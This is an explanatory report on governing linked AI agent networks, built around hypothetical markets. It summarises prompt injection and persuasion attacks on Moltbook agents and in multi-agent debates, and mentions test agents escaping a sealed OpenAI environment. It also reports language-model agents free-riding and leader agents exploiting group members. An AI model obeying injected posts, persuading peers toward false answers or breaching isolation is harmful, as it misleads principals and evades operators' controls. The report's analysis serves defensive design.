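These figures are invented, and the same average can describe different networks. An average of 0.3 across the link could mean that one agent in ten is a bridge agent and that each compromised bridge agent reaches three agents on the other side. Millgate could then concentrate on a tenth of its members. But if the average is 0.3 because every agent crosses occasionally, Millgate has to watch them all.

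### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched on 27 January 2026, is the largest public example of agents with different owners and instructions interacting freely. It looks like Reddit, with communities, votes and comments, but only agents are supposed to post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents are also used elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. An agent that reads both Moltbook and its owner's email is a bridge agent, and the two places are unlikely to have the same rules.

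Nobody knows how many agents take part, and the published counts measure different things. The highest comes from the site's own homepage. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports what researchers at the security company Wiz found when the site left its database open to anyone. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers profiles gathered over 40 days, and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) covers the agents behind nine days of posts and comments.

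| Count | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2.8 million | Agents claimed on the homepage | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |
| About 1.5 million | Agents' access keys in the exposed database | *The Moltbook Illusion* |
| Over 770,000 | Registered agents in a study by Yee and Sharma | Ruan |
| Over 120,000 | Agent profiles collected in 40 days | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
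| About 90,700 | Active agents in Yee and Sharma's study | Ruan |
| 27,269 | Agents active in nine days | Zhang and colleagues |
| About 17,000 | Human accounts behind the 1.5 million keys | *The Moltbook Illusion* |

The largest count of agents is about 100 times the smallest. Some of the gap exists because the counts were taken on different dates, and much of it probably comes from registered agents that never did anything. Figures from the exposed database work out to an average of 88 agents per human account, so a vote among agents on Moltbook would be weak evidence of what 1.5 million independent parties wanted. The 2026 study *Let There Be Claws*, relying on early reports, describes checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account as weak or absent.

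Counts of attacks are just as hard to compare. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours, including 60 copies of one post from a single source. Another disclosure showed that outsiders could edit any existing post without logging in, so a post could become unsafe after someone had checked it. Zhang and colleagues classified 3.7% of the attacks they found as prompt injection and 31.9% as social engineering, which manipulates the reader through ordinary persuasion or deceit. Hostile posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding by Manik that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action, but much of that could be harmless advice.

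These figures describe what agents were exposed to. To estimate a growth factor like the 0.9 in the example, researchers would need to know how many readers obeyed a hostile post and how many others each of them then reached. Engagement is a poor substitute, because an agent may reply to a post to warn others about it.

People also caused some of the trouble. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write the text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and describes people getting around the site's verification to run spam and injection campaigns. A better-behaved model would not have stopped an owner who wanted an agent to send spam.

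### Did Moltbook's agents develop their own rules?

The studies seem to disagree about whether the agents formed a society. Zhang and colleagues report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Yee and Sharma also found norms forming, according to Ruan, although agents' attempts at cooperative tasks succeeded only 6.7% of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the social side of the site largely failed to emerge. Almost 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

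The studies' findings on agents' conduct are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured reciprocity (how often agents returned one another's interactions) at 4.1%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues measured it at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Agents evidently produced a lot of text about governance very quickly, but there is much less evidence that the text worked as rules by changing what other agents did.

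It is also unclear how much of this the agents came up with themselves. Moltbook gave them a file of instructions that suggested topics, including AI life. *The Moltbook Illusion* separated human influence from the agents' own activity by comparing behaviour before and after an unplanned interruption. The site went down after the database leak and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it restarted. This is a clever test, but owners who reconnected may have differed from those who didn't.

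The most useful finding for anyone connecting two networks is that agents ignored Moltbook's general guidance, such as advice to stay on topic and vote for good posts, until the site turned it into an explicit step in the checklist they carried out, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found. Quayside could expect visiting agents to ignore a page of general advice too. Ruan compared the wider OpenClaw ecosystem with a list of 64 functions that a working society's institutions should perform. At most 19% had any publicly documented counterpart, and almost none of that amounted to active governance. The list comes from a sociological theory that not everyone accepts, so the percentage matters less than the near-absence of active governance.

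### One persuasive agent

A filter that looks for commands will miss an agent that persuades by arguing well. Researchers have studied this in debates, where several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026), one persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. Adding agents, rounds of debate or simple warnings in the prompt didn't reliably help. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024) reported similar results with older models, including a drop of up to 30% in the other agents' accuracy.

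In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues studied an agent that hears from several peers and then decides on behalf of its principal. It became less accurate as the number of adversaries grew, as its peers became more capable and as their arguments got longer. This is a problem for Millgate, because anyone who can register fifty agents can supply many capable adversaries that make long arguments.

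Some results are more encouraging. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reason before answering resist persuasion better, and that an agent's influence fades as it passes through several others. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that a single dissenter with the right answer makes agents much less likely to give in. It also points to a weakness in many debate experiments. A model may change its answer on a second attempt even if nobody argues with it, so the paper compares each agent with one that gets the same amount of computing but no message from a peer.

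The debates had correct answers and took place within one group, so they don't directly measure what happens between two markets. But they make it plausible that a bridge agent could return from Quayside with a changed view of Millgate's rules. For instance, a wholesaler might persuade it that the allergen rule doesn't apply to imported spices, and it might repeat this to others in good faith, in a message that wouldn't look like an attack. In other experiments, small committed minorities overturned conventions, and a selfish newcomer made GovSim's fishing groups more likely to collapse, although the newcomer's own catch may explain the damage.

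### Finding contradictions before the agents do

Before Millgate and Quayside connect, they can compare their rulebooks. *Normative Conflict Resolution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), by Wamberto Vasconcelos, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman, gives a method for this. The method expresses each rule in a formal language as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, along with the agents, actions and conditions it covers. Software then looks for a case that falls under two incompatible rules.

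Suppose Millgate requires sellers to publish the price of every sale above 100, and Quayside forbids them to publish the price of fish. The software would find that the rules conflict for fish sales above 100 that are subject to both rulebooks. One of the markets can then narrow its rule to exclude only those sales. For example, Millgate could exempt fish sold to Quayside's members.

The method can also find indirect conflicts if someone has recorded how one action involves another. For example, Quayside might require a public receipt for every sale. The software can detect that this conflicts with a ban on publishing prices only if someone has recorded that receipts contain prices.

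Once two markets find where their rules overlap, they still have to decide which rule gives way. Under long-standing legal principles, the rule from the higher authority wins, or the later rule, or the more specific one. These principles work well inside one legal system but badly between independent markets, where neither operator has authority over the other. If the later rule wins, each operator can keep reissuing its rules, and if the more specific one wins, each can rewrite its rules more narrowly. The markets therefore have to agree on priorities before they connect, which is a bargaining problem like the one between the Lantern and Okafor over who checks a shipment.

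Formal comparison works well for rules about prices, dates and quotas. It is much less useful for a rule like "do not deceive", because the markets may agree on the wording but disagree about whether "picked this morning" is a lie. A language model could compare two plain-English rulebooks and flag possible conflicts for people to check, but it would probably miss some and flag others that don't exist.

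### Four ways to connect

| Arrangement | Where it works best | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's rules apply | Quotas, formats and procedures | Visitors can bring home what their own network would have blocked | Normal on existing platforms, but Moltbook shows how little a lax host protects its visitors |
| The stricter rule applies | Safety rules that differ only in degree | Honest members of the lax network pay for extra checks | Familiar from law, which is only an analogy for agents |
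| A gateway translates and filters | Different vocabularies and known types of attack | Delay, mistakes and a powerful intermediary | Detailed proposals, and tests that cast doubt on simple defences against persuasion |
| The networks refuse to connect | Harm that nobody can undo | Lost trade, and pressure to get around the ban | A supposedly sealed test environment at OpenAI leaked |

If the host's rules apply, a Millgate agent follows Quayside's rules while it is visiting Quayside. This is simple because each operator enforces only its own rules on its own servers. It fails when the agent returns to Millgate, for the same reasons that bridge agents are dangerous. The markets also have to decide which of them is the host when a buyer on one deals directly with a seller on the other. Aviation has a similar problem. Reid and colleagues point out that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves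 two regulators and two air traffic control systems, but is routine because both countries work within a common international framework. Two markets that use the host's rules would also need at least a small set of shared rules for identity, records and disputes.

Applying the stricter rule protects the more cautious network. If Millgate allows 200 queries an hour and Quayside allows 500, a visiting agent keeps to 200. European law does something comparable by generally requiring companies that send personal data abroad to make sure it keeps a similar level of protection. But neither rule is stricter when they protect different things, as when one market requires every buyer to be identified and another requires privacy. Strict rules can also be impossible to combine. If one market requires delivery before eight in the morning for freshness and another bans vans before eight because of the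 noise, an agent cannot deliver without breaking one of the rules. Such conflicts become more likely as an agent joins more networks.

The cost also falls unevenly. A Quayside seller who has never had a complaint would have to pay for allergen tests to sell to Millgate. That expense may be justified for allergens, but it would be hard to justify for a rule about the colour of crates. The markets would therefore do better to apply the stricter rule only where a breach could cause serious harm.

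### Gateways and permeability

A gateway is a checkpoint that every message between the two networks must pass through. It can rewrite an ambiguous date such as "03-07-2026" so that both sides read it the same way, and reject anything that isn't a valid order, receipt or query. It can also strip hidden text and have a separate agent paraphrase the rest. That agent should not be able to buy, send or delete anything, which limits the damage if a hostile instruction takes it over. The gateway can also label each piece of information with its origin. If the labels stay attached as agents pass the information on, investigators can trace an outbreak to its source. Reid and colleagues recommend all of these measures in some form.

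In the contagion example, a gateway that blocked only a quarter of the compromises in each direction would be just enough to stop the outbreak. Real outbreaks could be much harder to stop, and a filter's success rate would fall as attackers learned to avoid it. The results from Moltbook and the debates suggest that persuasion may get through a filter built to find hidden commands. It would be safer to let only fixed forms cross the link, with no free text. Restaurants could still order tomatoes, but their agents could no longer negotiate an unusual delivery or explain a complaint.

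In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked markets for agents a sandbox economy. They define its permeability as the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside world and vice versa. In a fully permeable economy, agents simply take part in the ordinary human economy. In a sealed one, a crash or a fraud would stay inside. They warn that a failure among agents could spread to the rest of the economy, and compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

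Permeability is a matter of degree, and operators can set it separately for messages, money and tools. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If Quayside's agents traded in credits and could convert only 1,000 a day, a runaway agent couldn't empty its owner's bank account overnight. It could still run up debts in credits, and an honest buyer with an urgent order costing 1,500 credits would have to wait.

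*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes keeping agent markets apart from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and people would check payments, code and messages before they took effect outside the market. This is hard to reconcile with the point in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so real-time human oversight will often be impossible. People could approve a few large transactions a day, but not every small purchase. Neither paper tests its proposals on agents, and the designs still need prototypes.

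A gateway also gives its operator a lot of power. The operator would see every trade between the two markets, and could delay some sellers' orders or block them as suspicious. Millgate and Quayside would need the same audits and appeals for the gateway as for their own enforcement. They would also need a plan for when it fails, because a gateway that lets everything through when it fails offers no protection if an attack disables it.

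### Refusing the connection

If Quayside sold untested allergy medicines, Millgate might reasonably refuse to connect at all. Millgate's members would then lose whatever they could have gained from the trade. Tomašev and colleagues accept this loss for some purposes, and suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed environment first. But they consider a permanently sealed economy useless, because agents are only worth having if they deal with people and ordinary businesses.

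Sealing a network is also hard in practice. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its hacking test apart, but they found each other through a shared store of software packages. Millgate could block every message from Quayside and still be connected to it through a translation service or the Lantern's agent.

Tomašev and colleagues describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls. Millgate can stay separate only if every member cooperates, but each gains by keeping an undisclosed connection to cheaper suppliers. Millgate could in principle prevent this by banning its members from also joining Quayside, but it can't see what they do elsewhere, and some might leave for Quayside.

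A less drastic rule would let the Lantern trade on both markets with two separate agents that share no memory, tools or messages. The owner could compare the prices herself and tell each agent what to buy. Passing information between the markets through her would be slower, but a hostile instruction written for a language model is unlikely to work on her.

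## What happens when networks with different rules compete?

If the Lantern finds Millgate's rules too expensive, it can close its account and trade only on Quayside instead of breaking them. If enough members did the same, Millgate would have few members left to follow its rules, however good the rules were.

### Where members might go

One prediction is that members leave for the network with the lightest rules. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) gives the reasoning in a model of banks competing for depositors. A bank that monitors transactions more closely causes more delays, freezes more innocent accounts and raises more privacy concerns, so depositors have a reason to prefer a less vigilant bank. Each bank also gets only part of the benefit of its own monitoring, so it monitors too little. Okafor is in a similar position if he pays for allergen tests on Millgate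 while a rival on Quayside sells untested spices.

The opposite prediction is that members move to the network where rules make dealings safer. A restaurant that has received mislabelled nuts may pay more to buy on a network that can remove sellers for breaking its rules. As honest traders leave Quayside, a larger share of the remaining sellers are there to avoid checks, which gives the remaining honest traders a stronger reason to leave. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a related process in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling.

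Both predictions could be right, but about different rules. Restaurants have good reason to join a market that punishes short deliveries, which hurt them, while wholesalers have no such reason to join one that punishes price-fixing. Diners aren't members of either market, so a rule that protects only them is the least likely to survive competition between markets.

### People who could choose their group

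In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* that let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. The 84 participants played in seven sets of 12 for 30 rounds. In every round, each person picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to pay into that group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, including those who had paid nothing. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend each of these to raise another member's earnings by 1 token or lower them by 3.

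If all 12 people join one group and contribute everything, each earns 32 + 20 = 52. If nobody contributes, each earns 40. But a person who puts 20 into the shared fund gets back only about 2.7 of it, so they would gain 17.3 by keeping the money. The other 11 can cancel that gain by spending six punishment tokens, about half a token each, to take 18 away from that person.

| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
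|---|---|---|
| Chose this group in the first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Average contribution in the first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings in the first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Chose this group in the last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution in the last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings in the last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

According to the abstract, which Giberson (2006) quotes in a blog post, "the entire population" moved to the sanctioning group, but six of the 84 people were outside it at the end. The early rounds matter more for a new network. Before the fifth round, people in the sanctioning group earned about 6 tokens a round less than the others, so anyone who judged the two groups on those rounds alone would have wrongly chosen the one without sanctions.

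*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw the higher earnings under sanctions could have been due to chance. The early reluctance to choose sanctions didn't reappear, since between 53% and 69% of people chose them in the first round, but the early losses reappeared in every laboratory.

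This is good evidence that a network with sanctions can win members from one without. But the sanctions protected members from each other, nobody outside the groups could be harmed, and moving between them was free. Lo Iacono and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how expensive sanctions can become before the advantage disappears.

### Language models with the same choice

In early 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave language models this choice in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds with the same payoffs. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. The agents couldn't talk, and the software changed their names every round so that none could build a reputation. The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

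| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
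| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The reasoning models, shown in the last five rows, contributed less than every ordinary model, and several often free-rode. o1-mini wrote, correctly, that the group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most.

The ordinary models' choices look like those of the human participants, but people moved to the sanctioning group over many rounds. Llama 3.3 chose it 523 times out of 525 over five runs, so it must have started there. The model already had this preference, so the result is little evidence of whether agents learn from experience which network is better.

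The models also used sanctions differently from people, who punished 1.66 times for every reward. No model punished more often than it rewarded. A reward moves one token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. At high reasoning, o3-mini averaged only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. At medium reasoning, it always joined the sanctioning group but contributed only about half its tokens, so Millgate can't tell from an agent's readiness to accept strict rules how well it will cooperate.

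When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote the prompt for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely remained. It is less clear that reasoning caused the contrast, because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differ from the ordinary ones in more than how much reasoning they do. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how Llama's generous agents would have fared in a group with a free-rider like o1-mini.

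### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated this choice of groups with newer models, but studies from 2026 cover parts of it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), eight newer models defected essentially every time in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and only the older GPT-4o didn't. This fits the reasoning models' poor results. When the game is repeated, newer models adjust to how their partners play. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Such agents might behave well on a market full of reliable traders and badly on one full of cheats, which would widen the difference between Millgate and Quayside.

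The evidence on punishment is worse for Millgate. The chance to punish raises contributions in human groups, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found no benefit at any model size, and some of its agents directed more punishment at members who contributed more. Peer punishment may therefore not help networks of agents as it helped human groups. Fines from an operator differ because the operator can at least aim them at the right members.

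Agents may not look for a better network at all. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in groups that differed in wealth and offered each a free move to another group. Agents on eight of fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. When the richest other group invited them, nearly all the GPT-4o agents moved, but at most 3% of those on several newer models did. But when their own group turned against them, at least 92% of agents on 14 of the 15 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. This evidence is indirect because the groups had no rulebooks to compare. In practice, the Lantern's owner, rather than an agent, chooses a market, and she can read the fee schedule.

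Group size may matter too. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), strategies written by language models competed over many simulated generations. Selection between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of three games when groups had four agents, but selfish strategies took over in all three when groups had 64.

### When joining pays

Suppose a principal values access to all agents at 10, access to half of them at 5, and so on. Complying with Millgate's rules reduces the principal's payoff by 3. Let *s* be the share of agents that belong to Millgate.

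If members still deal with outsiders, a member gets 10 − 3 = 7 and an outsider gets 10. Nobody gains by joining, however many others have joined.

If each side deals only with its own, a member gets 10*s* − 3 and an outsider gets 10(1 − *s*). Joining pays when

10*s* − 3 > 10(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 0.65

Now suppose the rules also make dealings among members safer, which adds 4 to the value of access to everyone. A member gets 14*s* − 3, and joining pays when

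14*s* − 3 > 10(1 − *s*), which means *s* > 13/24 ≈ 0.54

| Share of agents in Millgate | Outsider | Member, if the rules add nothing | Member, if the rules add 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 65% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 100% | – | 7 | 11 |

Below the threshold, members do better by leaving, and each departure gives the rest more reason to leave. Above it, outsiders keep joining until everyone is a member. The same rulebook can therefore end up with everyone or no one as a member, depending on how many members it starts with.

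The bottom row also shows that if the rules add nothing, full membership leaves everyone with 7, although they would all have 10 if Millgate didn't exist. A network that already has 70% of agents could still reach full membership, because an outsider would get 3 and a member 4. So a network's growth doesn't prove that its rules are good.

Useful rules can spread even if members don't exclude outsiders, but they need more members at the start. If members deal with everyone, a member gets 10 + 4*s* − 3, which beats an outsider's 10 only when *s* exceeds 0.75. The same threshold applies if every member keeps a second agent on Quayside, because outsiders can then still reach everybody and have less reason to join.

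A new network starts far below any of these thresholds. Millgate could ask principals to sign an agreement that takes effect only once more than 54% of them have signed, or it could pay early members. At a share of 40%, a member gets 2.6 and an outsider gets 6, so the payment would have to exceed 3.4.

### Does the threat of leaving restrain an operator?

Once Millgate has grown, its operator might start to exploit members, for instance by charging hidden fees. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, analyse how far members can prevent this by leaving. In their model, a group of *m* agents, including its leader, shares a fixed cost κ in each round. Ordinary members also lose ℓ by giving up control. Joining an honest group pays if

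*m* ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

The leader can gain *d* a round by exploiting one member. The members can't leave for *L* rounds, and α is the chance that the exploited member then notices and goes. If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, the threat of losing that member keeps the leader honest only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδ^*L* / (*d*(1 − δ^*L*))

In one example, the cost is 30, the loss of control is worth 20, the gain from exploitation is 1, the victim has a 50% chance of leaving, and δ^*L* = 0.8. Joining is then worthwhile in groups of at least 3, but the leader stays honest only in groups of up to 8. In a group of 8, one departure raises the leader's share of the cost from 3.75 to 4.29. In a group of 30, it raises that share from 1 to 1.03, which the leader will hardly notice.

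Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 language-model agents. Several competing groups kept forming, but no arrangement lasted. Agents gathered in large groups to cut costs, leaders exploited them, and the members left to form new groups. GPT-6 Sol, the larger of the two models they compared, started exploiting members more often than GPT-6 Luna in identical situations.

The size limit depends on how the leader benefits from members. If Millgate's operator takes a commission, each departure costs it the same whether it has 8 members or 8,000. The limit also assumes that members leave one at a time and that nobody replaces them. The threat of leaving would be much stronger if members left together, and weaker if newcomers kept arriving.

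### How browser makers exclude rule-breakers

Web browsers provide a real-world example of exclusion. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority, which confirms that the site controls its web address. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust and remove those that break the rules.

In 2011, intruders used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used against people in Iran. The main browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. In 2017, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, because Symantec had repeatedly failed to issue them properly. Symantec sold the business to a competitor. In 2024, Google and Mozilla decided to stop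 trusting new certificates from Entrust because of a long series of compliance failures.

The threshold helps explain why this works. Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of the world's browser use, so a website whose certificate fails in Chrome loses most of its visitors. A certificate authority can't make up for that loss by serving users of a more tolerant browser.

Millgate lacks most of what makes the removals effective:

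- **A checkpoint.** Nearly every visit to a website passes through one of a few browsers. No single program stands between all agents, although payment companies and the suppliers of the leading models come closest.
- **Clear evidence.** Chrome requires authorities to record new certificates in public logs, so outsiders can find a faulty one and prove the breach. Nobody can prove from a log entry that "picked this morning" was a lie.
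- **Easy replacement.** A website can get a certificate from another authority quickly and often for free. Even so, Chrome took more than a year to phase out Symantec because so many sites relied on it. Restaurants might have no other source of tomatoes if Millgate removed a dominant wholesaler.
- **Slow re-entry.** A new authority has to pass audits and win each browser maker's approval. A banned agent may be back the same day under another name.

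A more basic problem with the comparison is that browser makers have broadly similar rules, so a removed certificate authority has no large rival network to join. Their record shows that exclusion can discipline a supplier, but not that strict rules win when a lax alternative is available.

Even here, browser makers' power is controversial. Google operates a certificate authority as well as a browser, so it polices its own competitors. A European Union law of 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-approved issuers. Browser makers can take precautions after a security breach, but they no longer have the final say over which issuers are on the list.

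### Incompatible standards

Principals who want common rules may still be unable to adopt them if their suppliers' agents use different identity systems and message formats. Suppose three incompatible networks have 45%, 35% and 20% of agents. None reaches the 54% threshold, and a member of the largest gets 14 × 0.45 − 3 = 3.3, compared with 11 if all agents shared one network.

*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that competing platforms, left to themselves, may do too little to provide a common standard for verifying agents. It also finds that a shared standard can start adoption in cases where everyone would otherwise stay out and be worse off for it.

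A common message format isn't enough to make switching easy. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* points out that an agent's code may run on several platforms while its stored memory and the reputation a platform gave it stay behind. Okafor might have five years of excellent ratings on Millgate and still start on Quayside with none. That makes him less likely to leave, whether Millgate's rules are good or bad.

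Every member could get the full 11 without the three networks merging if each network accepted the others' credentials and dealings across networks were as safe as those within them. But a principal could then join the least demanding network and trade everywhere, so mutual recognition would reward the network with the laxest rules. To prevent this, the networks would need a common minimum set of rules and the right to audit each other.

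### Safety rules that shut out rivals

Companies have used safety rules against competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote against plastic, and they narrowly won. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to protect this conduct from competition law. Millgate's council of restaurants and wholesalers would be open to the same tactic, particularly if anyone could gain a vote by registering another agent.

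A rule with a good purpose can still be unfair in its details. In 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it made apps ask users for permission to track them. The authority found that Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate and that it hurt smaller publishers most, though it didn't object to the goal of protecting privacy.

Agents have already led to such a dispute. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, claiming that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as software. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a smaller competitor. They could both be right, because a marketplace has good reason to want agents to identify themselves and also profits if customers can't use a rival's agent.

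Competition law is a particular problem for networks that exclude outsiders, because an agreement among competitors not to deal with another business may be an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed in order to compete. In the joining model, exclusion brings in new members only once the network has more than half of all agents, so a network is most likely to face legal trouble at the size where exclusion starts to work.

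European guidelines create a similar tension. They treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. Millgate's rules are deliberately mandatory, so they would fail the last condition. That wouldn't make them illegal, but Millgate would have to justify them on their merits. Its case would be stronger if it published objective criteria, applied them equally to the operator's own agents, and excluded members only for breaches that create a real risk.

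A joint log that lets wholesalers see each other's prices would help Millgate detect collusion, but it would also help the wholesalers collude, so only the operator or an independent auditor should see the full record.

### Voluntary standards, licensed regulators and public minimum rules

Competition between networks does least for people outside them, so the remaining question is who should protect those people.

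| | Voluntary standards | Licensed private regulators | Public minimum rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Industry bodies | Government | Government |
| Who works out the methods | Industry bodies and companies | Competing private regulators | Government, often with help from standards bodies |
| Can a company escape by changing networks? | Yes | No, but it can change regulators | Not within the same jurisdiction |
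| Main danger | The rules omit harms to outsiders | Regulators compete by being lenient | The rules are vague or out of date |

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue against relying on industry or government alone. Governments struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies have the expertise, but many of the decisions are about values, not engineering. They cite a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization that offers statistical measures of bias, which courts and regulators normally judge case by case.

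Their alternative adds a private regulator between the government and the company. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators, which the government licenses and audits, develop ways to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. For Millgate, the government might set a maximum rate of undeclared allergens. One regulator might test random crates, while another might train software to spot suspicious declarations. A regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

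Companies could choose the most lenient regulator, which would bring back the race to the lightest rules, this time among regulators. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies whose products they rated paid them. Hadfield and Clark's design relies on government audits to prevent such a race, so the government still needs enough expertise to recognise poor regulation. The design suits harms that inspectors can count, such as undeclared allergens, better than price-fixing, because nobody knows how much price-fixing goes undetected. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate.

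*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) places regulatory markets on a range from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement. These arrangements can also work together. Suppose the law requires every agent's principal to take precautions that cost 2, regardless of network. Leaving Millgate then saves 1 instead of 3. If members of each network deal only with each other, the joining threshold falls from 54% to 46%. If members still deal with outsiders, it falls from 75% to 25%. A modest public minimum can therefore greatly help a stricter voluntary network, because the lax network loses most of its price advantage.

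Public rules can be precise. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a generative AI service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. They add that nobody yet knows how the standard affects the quality and cost of the services.

### What official bodies ask for

As of October 2026, official bodies mostly ask each organisation to control its own agents. None of the four below appears to require agents with different principals to accept common rules before dealing with each other.

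The Australian report by Reid and colleagues advises organisations to work out which governance tier their agents operate in, choose controls to match and decide whether to deploy at all. It makes no policy recommendations, but it identifies for policymakers who could act on each risk and where neither a single organisation nor a voluntary coalition can close the gap.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. It asks organisations to assess risks in advance, limit what their agents can do, keep named people accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give users the information they need to act responsibly.

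In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering security, identity and how agents from different suppliers can work together. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but common ways to identify agents would make it much easier for networks to recognise each other's credentials.

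The European Union goes furthest in making duties compulsory. Its AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. An agent that orders vegetables probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even where the duties apply, they cover each company's own system, so the Lantern and Okafor could both comply while their agents interpret the same delivery date differently.
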